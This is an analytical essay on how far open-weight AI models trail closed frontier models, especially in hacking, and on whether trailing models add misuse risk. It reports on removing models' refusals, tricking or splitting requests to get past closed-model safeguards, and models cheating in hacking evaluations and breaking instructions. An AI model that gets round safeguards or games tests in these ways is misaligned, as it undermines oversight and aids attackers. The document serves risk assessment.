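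These results do not show a consistent trend. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, while Cloutier and colleagues found that open models were catching up faster. Epoch AI's list included no newer estimate of the general lag as of the end of October 2026, and closed models have improved a lot since its last one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November, 15 points above the best score in May's data.

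### Hacking

Hacking is the only dangerous skill for which several groups have measured a separate lag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first estimate in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

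AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking encryption. Eighteen require only a technical background, and eight require an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

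The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack on its own. In The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold in a company's network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even when new. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than AISI's headline range.

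A long attack magnifies small differences in reliability. With one try at each of 32 steps, a model that succeeded at 98 per cent of steps would finish 52 per cent of its attacks, while one that succeeded at 95 per cent would finish only 19 per cent. The two would score almost the same on separate short tasks. The effect is smaller in practice because models can retry a failed step, but they must also keep track of earlier findings and plan their next steps over many hours.

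A model can also get stuck on one step that needs a skill it lacks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has far fewer ranges.

CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, which matches the result of AISI's short tasks. CAISI used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text, and ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. In ExploitBench, the model is given each flaw and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the available marks, against 41 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 57 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

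The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights in late July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32 per cent on ExploitBench for Kimi K3 and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

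The joint assessment does not convert these results into a lag in months. But GPT-5.5 had scored 41 per cent in CAISI's earlier test and came out 95 days before Kimi K3's weights, so Kimi K3 was probably more than three months behind at building exploits. This lower limit is rough, because GLM-5.2's score changed by three points between the two tests.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which its average doesn't show. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, someone who tries ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real companies have security staff and alarms that would catch some of the failed attempts, and The Last Ones has neither. Even so, measuring the lag by average scores may understate what a patient attacker can do with an unreliable model.

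Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 soon afterwards, on 14 August 2026, but delayed the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that the model scored 54 per cent on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score two months earlier. Z.ai had not changed the base model, so the gain came from later training. The company acknowledged that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and confirming flaws than at exploiting them deeply or running a complete operation, the same pattern AISI found in GLM-5.2.

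The Anthropic paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own. A model with this ability was therefore available to download less than five months after Anthropic first announced one. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in warning about open models, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

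The most recent estimate of the hacking lag uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier. The wording of Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, suggests that this lag is counted back from October. If so, it was about seven weeks shorter when GLM-5.3's weights came out, or around five months, which is within AISI's range.

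| Published | Source | Open model and test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, simulated attacks | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
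| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, several hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, ExploitBench and one simulated attack | None named | Not estimated |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking index | Closed frontier of spring 2026 | 6–7 months |

### Budgets, effort and unreleased models

Testers limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, and AISI found that raising this limit changes both how capable models appear and how fast the frontier seems to move. A low limit probably makes the lag look shorter on long attacks, because the strongest models keep making progress after weaker ones have stalled. But the limit doesn't explain the four-month lag on short tasks, because the open models still matched the same closed ones when AISI repeated that comparison with 20 times as many tokens and a larger set of tasks.

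The same number of tokens also costs very different amounts on different models. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times. Repeated attempts help if the model fails by bad luck, but not if it lacks a skill the attack requires.

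The measured gap also depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means looking for the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out a model's best performance. AISI did no special elicitation for open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests dropped by 5 to 10 per cent without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Once the weights are public, thousands of people can look for such improvements, so an open model may turn out to be closer to the frontier than it seemed at release.

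Cheating, on the other hand, can inflate scores, because a tester who misses it will credit the model with a skill it did not use. AISI has found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at some multistage attacks but break its instructions in separate tests.

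Nearly all published estimates of the lag leave out closed models that their developers have not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Llama 3.1 405B was about 16 months behind GPT-4 counting from GPT-4's release, and about 23 months behind counting from the end of its training. They also estimate that Anthropic finished training Mythos 114 days before it released Fable 5 to the public. Counting from the end of training would add roughly four to seven months to the lag in these two cases, minus any time the open developers held their own finished models before release.

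### Biology

The work by AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI described here includes no comparable measurement of the lag for biological misuse. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and the model answered more often and in more detail than American models. But CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. The result shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards, but it does not measure the model's biology capability.

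On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 per cent and three leading American models scored between 79 and 83, each with a margin of error of about 3 points. General science tests like this are only weak evidence of how models compare in practical use, because a model could do well on such problems and still be of little help in a laboratory.

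AISI published two studies of biological AI in October 2026. One examined whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes open-weight protein models safer, and the other tested whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions. Neither measured how far open models trail closed ones in biology. Some specialised biology models, including protein models like those in the first study, already have open weights, so the most capable model for a particular biological task may not be a closed one. A policy that assumed the four- to seven-month hacking lag also holds for biology would be based on a guess.

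### When frontier performance reaches ordinary computers

The best open models are too large for a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. For example, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, which can run on a high-end gaming card once compressed, came out in June 2024 and scored 123 on Epoch AI's index. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 122.

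Epoch AI had listed no update to this estimate by the end of October 2026, so it may be out of date. For misuse, the later date matters mainly to people who want no hosting company to have a record of what they are doing. Others can rent the hardware for a large model, and AISI's figures suggest that even a long attack costs tens of dollars or less.

### What distillation contributes

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It could shorten the lag considerably, because a rival can copy some of what a closed model does without discovering the methods behind it. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company makes an advance and others work out how it was done. They say distillation makes such secrets even harder to keep.

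In the summer of 2026, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before Kimi K3, so any copying from the public model must have happened late in training. The Decoder points out that Kimi K3's uneven results would fit the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Fable's answers would contain plenty of programming but few exploits. A model trained on those answers could come close to Fable on general tests but remain much weaker at hacking.

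Other evidence makes this explanation less convincing. When CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it found only modest progress over an older DeepSeek model, particularly in hacking and mathematics. There is no reason for safety filters to block mathematics, so they cannot account for both weaknesses. GLM-5.3 then doubled its predecessor's exploit score within two months, which Z.ai attributes to more reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation for the model's results is that Z.ai is very good at its work, having developed the GLM series since 2021.

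None of this evidence shows by how many months distillation shortens the lag. The answer would affect how a trailing-frontier policy should treat closed models. Copying a model's outputs requires access to it, so if distillation accounts for much of rivals' progress, a developer can lengthen the lag by limiting a dangerous model to a few trusted partners. Limiting access will delay rivals much less if they mostly rediscover the methods themselves.

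## How fast competitors copy innovations in other industries

Economists have studied how quickly firms catch up with an innovator since the 1950s, and their estimates range from about a year to almost half a century. Much of this range comes from studies measuring different things. Learning time is how long rivals take to find out about an innovation, copying time is how long they take to make their own version, and adoption time is how long potential users take to start using the innovation. Rivals might hear about a new machine within a year and sell a similar one after three, while many factories keep using the old kind for another 20 years.

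The lag between closed and open-weight models is mostly the time it takes to copy a model. It ends when one developer publishes a comparable model, even if hardly anyone has downloaded it yet. Policymakers would probably expect too short a lag if they relied on figures for how quickly competitors learn about an innovation, and they would expect a far longer lag than developers have shown if they relied on figures for how long adoption takes.

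### How soon rivals find out

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how quickly industrial information leaks, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They had the details of how a new product or process worked within about a year. If development takes longer than 18 months, competitors will often know about a product before it goes on sale.

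Engineers share some of this information in conversation. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that much of what they need to know is too specialised to appear in publications, so they ask other specialists. Those specialists often work for competing firms, because competitors have faced the same problems.

Publication speeds up copying further. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to trace how ideas moved through the American economy. The typical lag between firms was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for the same companies' technology. Both figures are longer than Mansfield's, probably because a citation appears only after the second firm has done some work and written it up. The difference between them suggests that companies that publish their research give rivals a head start of a year or more.

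### How soon they can copy it

In 1981, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied how firms copy new products. As Mansfield recounts in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they chose major firms in the north-eastern United States more or less at random and collected data on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Rivals had already copied 34 of these. For the other 14, the researchers used detailed estimates from the innovating firm.

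They counted copying time from the start of the imitator's research to the day its product went on sale. On average, copying took about 70 per cent as long as the original development and cost about 65 per cent as much. But for about half of the products, copying took either less than 40 per cent of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator had taken. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had technical experience that its rivals lacked.

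The 70 per cent figure does not give the gap between the two launches, because that also depends on when the imitator starts. Suppose the innovator takes T years, and the imitator starts s years after the innovator did and works for 0.7T years. The copy then goes on sale s + 0.7T − T years after the original, which simplifies to s − 0.3T. For a product that took three years to develop, the results are:

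| When the imitator starts | s | Lag between launches |
|---|---|---|
| When the original goes on sale | 3 years | 25 months |
| 18 months into the original's development | 1.5 years | 7 months |
| 12 months into the original's development | 1 year | 5 weeks |

The two earlier starting dates are the ends of Mansfield's range for when rivals hear of a development decision. The example combines averages from separate studies, so the exact lags mean little. Still, an imitator in this example gains more by starting early than by working twice as fast from the launch date.

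Copying seems to have become much faster during the twentieth century. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured the time between the commercial introduction of 46 major products and the arrival of competitors. The average fell from almost 33 years at the start of the century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Because the 46 products are spread over a century, the average for any one period is based on only a few of them. The interval also depends on whether other firms wanted to enter the market, since a firm that could copy a product may see no profit in it.

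### How soon most users adopt it

Innovations can spread slowly even when competitors can buy them. *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) followed twelve innovations, including a continuous mining machine for coal, through four American industries. It generally took more than ten years after an innovation's first commercial use for all the major firms in an industry to adopt it. These firms usually did not have to work out how to make the new equipment, but they did have to decide that it was worth the money.

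Countries have taken decades to adopt new technologies. Using data on 166 countries, Comin and Hobijn estimated in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. In a 2008 draft, they put the average at 47 years, but the lag varied widely between countries. The first American patent for a steamboat dates from 1788, and the draft dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They also found that for every ten years later a technology was invented, countries adopted it 4.3 years faster on average.

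Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries for the World Intellectual Property Organization. Their average was 41 years, and some of the individual results were:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
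| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

This trend is weak evidence that the lag for AI will be almost nothing. The data end in 2023, so a technology from 2009 could not have shown a lag of more than 14 years, however slowly it spread. The 4G figure also counts people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. And solar power has spread slowly, even though it is a fairly recent invention.

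Adoption times matter for defenders, who may need thousands of hospitals and companies to install something. But these times are a poor guide to when misuse could begin, because a criminal can be one of the first users.

### Nuclear weapons

Copying an innovation can take years even after everyone knows it is possible. The United States showed the world that an atomic bomb worked when it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and its government published a general account of the project within days. Only seven other countries have openly tested a nuclear weapon since.

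| Country | First test | Years after the first American test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | 7 |
| France | February 1960 | 15 |
| China | October 1964 | 19 |
| India | May 1974 | 29 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 53 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61 |

Besides the published account, the Soviet Union had details of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, and other spies, and its first bomb closely followed that design. But Soviet engineers were short of uranium and had no plants for turning it into plutonium. Their first production reactor did not start until June 1948, 14 months before the first Soviet test. Even with the stolen design, the Soviet crash programme took four years to reach a test, about a third longer than the American project, which took just under three years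 from the army's takeover in August 1942.

British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and they brought much of its unwritten knowledge home. After the US Congress cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946, Britain still took until 1952 to test its own bomb, partly because it had to build its own reactors.

The later dates are weaker evidence of how hard the bomb was to copy. China began its programme only in 1955, so it was not trying to build a bomb for about half of its 19-year interval. Germany and Japan could have built one decades ago and chose not to. The long intervals in the table reflect treaties, alliances and political choices as well as secrecy and scarce materials.

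### Which of these conditions hold for AI

AI developers can try a rival's model on the day it comes out, which often shows them that an approach works before they know how. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the general outline of AlphaFold 2's design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It was slightly less accurate, scoring 80 against AlphaFold 2's 90 on one measure. Epoch AI had also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had its own reasoning model working about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

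Unwritten know-how probably slows copying less in AI than it did among the manufacturers Mansfield studied. AI researchers change employers often and talk to one another, and many still publish. But these exchanges also help the leaders, because OpenAI and Anthropic can read the papers of a company that publishes its weights and hire its staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

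Patents are unlikely to add much to the lag. In the 1981 study, firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of 11 per cent, and by 30 per cent for prescription drugs. For about half of the patented products, they thought the patent had delayed competitors by less than a few months. But Mansfield (1984) reports in *R&D and Innovation* that patents at least doubled the cost of copying for six of 33 products. For two unpatented products in the study, a patent would have made copying easier, because the application would have disclosed what the firm was keeping secret.

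Most innovators rely instead on being first. *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* (Jovanovic and Wang, 2025) models an industry in which patents do not work and innovators recover their costs during their lead. In the model, slowing the spread of ideas to lengthen that lead makes society worse off. The model covers how firms learn from one another but leaves out misuse, so it suggests that society loses something when a harmless capability is delayed, but it is not an argument against delaying a dangerous one.

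The largest obstacle for AI imitators is compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese open-weight developer, combined. Most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments, and Epoch AI found that even MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on these than on training their final models. If they could copy the leaders' methods, they would need far fewer experiments. Training also takes time, so a developer that learned everything about a new model on its release day would still be three months behind if its own training run took three months.

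Imitators can save some of the expense of copying by studying the product itself. A chemical company can analyse a competitor's product, and an AI company can do something similar through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a competitor's model. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold difference in compute, but probably not a tenfold one.

AI differs from all these industries because once one developer publishes a comparable model's weights, everyone else can download the model. Each of Mansfield's imitators had to develop and manufacture its own product, and every country that wanted a bomb needed its own plutonium or enriched uranium. The lag in AI therefore depends on the fastest imitator willing to publish, and an average across imitators will overstate it. For example, suppose five developers work independently, and each is equally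 likely to take any length of time from 6 to 18 months. They will take 12 months on average, but the first will finish after about 8.

Companies' willingness to publish model weights changes with their business strategy. Baidu had kept its models closed but released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. If the fastest imitators all kept their best models closed, open-weight models would fall further behind the frontier even if copying were no harder.

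### Cheaper training helps followers and leaders

Like uranium, compute is scarce and expensive, but a given AI capability requires less and less of it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) notes that training a program to label images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips did more work per dollar and better algorithms needed fewer calculations. The paper calls the combined result compute efficiency, meaning the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training compute.

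In their account, an improvement in compute efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given capability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the one with the most to spend, gets a better model for the same money. A university might therefore be able to build last year's best model, while the largest company uses the same improvements to build a better one. The leader can stay ahead while dangerous capabilities keep spreading.

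Pilz and colleagues assume, to keep the model simple, that each developer's spending stays constant, that all of them benefit equally from efficiency improvements, and that nobody can use anyone else's model. Under those assumptions, a developer with 1/k of the leader's budget matches the leader's current model once efficiency has grown k-fold. If efficiency is multiplied by r every year, that takes

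lag in years = log k / log r

The paper cites estimates that the compute needed for image classification halved every nine months and that AI chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years. Together, these imply that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3.6 each year (r ≈ 3.6). A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would then be 22 months behind, or 14 months if it also doubled its spending every year.

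By most estimates, open-weight developers have recently been only three to seven months behind the frontier. If efficiency alone explained a six-month lag across a tenfold gap in spending, efficiency would have to grow a hundredfold every year. It is more likely that some of the assumptions are wrong for open-weight developers. They borrow methods from the leaders and train on the leaders' outputs, and progress in image classification may be a poor guide to progress in language models.

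Other departures from the assumptions favour the leaders. Large companies have raised their spending faster than everyone else, and they keep some of their best algorithms secret. Published algorithms also help some developers more than others, because a developer with little compute gains nothing from an improvement that helps only very large models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested improvements on small language models and found that some, combined, had the same effect as up to 3.5 times as much compute. Others made the smallest models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew.

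The leaders' advantage can also disappear. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and more compute could improve them very little after that. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Once the leader reaches it, cheaper training lets everyone else catch up. If a dangerous task has such a ceiling, open-weight models will eventually match the frontier on that task.

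Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest spenders will usually be the first to build a model with a new dangerous capability, although they may not notice the capability without careful testing. This supports the premise that such capabilities appear first in closed models, if the largest spenders keep their best models closed. They allow for exceptions in biology, where some specialised models took very little compute to train. A small laboratory could be the first to build such a model and publish it.

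### Choosing a number of months

These studies cover lawful competition between manufacturers, mostly before 1990, so their figures are not evidence about AI. That includes Mansfield's figure for how fast product details leak, which could be cited to support a one-year lag, and Agarwal and Gort's, which could be cited to support three years. Even among those manufacturers, copying times varied so much that the average predicted little about any one product.

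They are more useful for judging when an existing estimate of the lag is out of date. If chips became harder for companies behind the leaders to obtain, the lag should lengthen. A published method that cuts the cost of training should shorten it, unless the method works only at the largest scale. The lag could also shorten suddenly if a well-funded company started publishing its weights. A rule with a fixed number of months would then affect different developers from the ones its authors had in mind.

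## Whether a model behind the frontier adds to misuse risk

A model behind the frontier can still add to misuse risk, because the more capable models that already exist would often give a criminal less help. The lag measures how long a capability has existed, but not whether criminals could use it during that time.

### Marginal uplift

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as the additional risk they create for society compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or another reference point. The marginal uplift behind that risk is whatever a release lets misusers do that they could not already do another way. An open model that describes a disease in the same detail as Wikipedia gives no marginal uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

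If H stands for the amount of help a misuser gets, then

marginal uplift = H(new model) − H(best substitute)

or zero if the substitute is better. The result depends heavily on which substitutes the analyst counts and how much help they really give.

Kapoor and colleagues break the analysis of misuse risk into six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the people likely to carry it out, works out how large the risk is without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could deal with that added risk, and states the remaining assumptions. They checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those six could not show that open models had made anything more dangerous, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

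A paper from early 2024 concluded that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the same models. It assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Open models have since become far better at hacking, so the assessment needs redoing.

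Kapoor and colleagues found that open models already added considerable risk in the other case, sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop. But once somebody fine-tuned an open image model to depict a particular person, people with no special skill could use it, and many image models ran on a phone or laptop.

### Why a stronger closed model may be a poor substitute

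Those image models did not have to be the best to do harm. Developers of closed image models could block requests for such pictures, while users of open ones could easily get round any restrictions. People who have a language model's weights can likewise remove its refusals.

Suppose a closed model could complete a harmful task 60 per cent of the time but refuses 19 out of 20 such requests. Someone who asks once has a 3 per cent chance of success. An open model that is half as good but never refuses gives the same person a 30 per cent chance, so it is ten times as helpful despite being far behind. If the person finds a trick that gets past the closed model's refusals half the time, that model also gives them a 30 per cent chance, and the open one adds nothing. Monitoring also makes the closed model less attractive, because someone who keeps trying may lose their account or come to the attention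 of the police, while nobody sees failed attempts on a private copy of an open model.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, produced the framework jointly. Developers can test a closed model with the same refusals and monitoring that customers will encounter. Tse and colleagues want developers to test an open model for the most that a well-resourced person could get it to do after modifying it. They add that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the model, after which ordinary users need no skill to use it without them.

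The same framework recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. This sensibly saves effort when a model is too weak to help anyone do serious harm. But if distance from the closed frontier is the only reason for them, the recommendation contains the same mistake, because a closed model that refuses to help with misuse does not provide the help that the open model would.

Closed models are often less well protected than this argument suggests. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people have misused closed systems through their ordinary interfaces, and that customers who fine-tune a hosted model can override its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are intrinsically safer. A developer who monitors requests still has to recognise misuse, which is hard because security professionals also look for software flaws, for legitimate reasons.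 In OpenAI's own hacking tests in 2025, o3 refused only 0.7 per cent of the time. For that kind of work, o3 was close to a full substitute for an open model of the same ability, except that OpenAI could monitor requests. Anthropic filters advanced hacking requests, which makes its public models much worse substitutes.

A closed model that the public cannot use does not reduce the marginal uplift that a criminal would get from a weaker model with open weights. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, did not reduce it while only vetted partners had access.

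Misusers can also combine models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that two models with different strengths may together enable more harm than either could alone. Someone could use a strong closed model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task and a weaker open model for the parts the closed one would refuse. They could then finish a task they would have failed without the open model, even if it were worse than the closed model at everything.

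### OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss

OpenAI had to estimate marginal uplift in August 2025, when it published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards making known biological threats.

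Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, addressed the first question by simulating an attack by a technically skilled group that had at least a million dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one copy to do as well as possible at biology with a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles. They used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers could match.

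They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model OpenAI had released that April. In biology, they also compared them with those of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The non-profit SecureBio helped run four further biology tests.

| Test of the fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that textbooks leave out | 1 point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
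| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not tested |

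OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below High too. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability open models already offered, but did not substantially advance it. When gpt-oss was tested before fine-tuning and without a browser, an existing open model scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

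The comparison could be wrong in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they also used fairly little training data and simple tools, and an attacker with more data and better tools might get more out of the model. Repeated attempts could also help, as Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75 per cent of the professional hacking puzzles with 367 tries at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but they would be hard to hide on a live system.

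For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that does not refuse, which OpenAI had never offered to the public. They treated its performance as the most that someone could get out of the public o3 by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 at full strength is a cautious way to check whether gpt-oss is below High, but it would be a poor way to estimate marginal uplift, because it assumes misusers have a substitute that few of them could fully obtain. The comparison with other open models avoids that problem, but Wallace and colleagues made it only for biology, so their results don't show whether gpt-oss advanced what open models could do in hacking.

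A required one-year lag would probably have stopped the release of gpt-oss, which matched o4-mini on general tests less than four months after OpenAI released o4-mini alongside o3. A rule based on marginal uplift over existing open models allowed it. The lag rule could also allow a release that the uplift rule would stop, if a model is more than a year behind the closed frontier in general but gives criminals something no earlier open model has given them.

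The models' marginal uplift was small, but they were not weak. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the best models on one of the biology tests, open and closed alike, scored within five percentage points of the estimated human expert level. A month before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had begun treating another of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

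### Thinking Machines' decision to release Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used a narrower comparison when it published the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. It acknowledged that neither was among the most capable models at the frontier. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company says it mainly asked whether publishing the two models' weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

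It began with its own tests. One set tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Another covered harmful requests more generally, including requests to act using tools. The last paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones, in text, images and sound and in 17 languages. Both models performed in line with other open-weight models.

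Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in weapons of mass destruction.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

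Evaluators found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allowed. Where they checked safeguards, they found none that were meaningfully weaker. Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests on weapons and hacking. These versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that the release was "not likely to add material risk".

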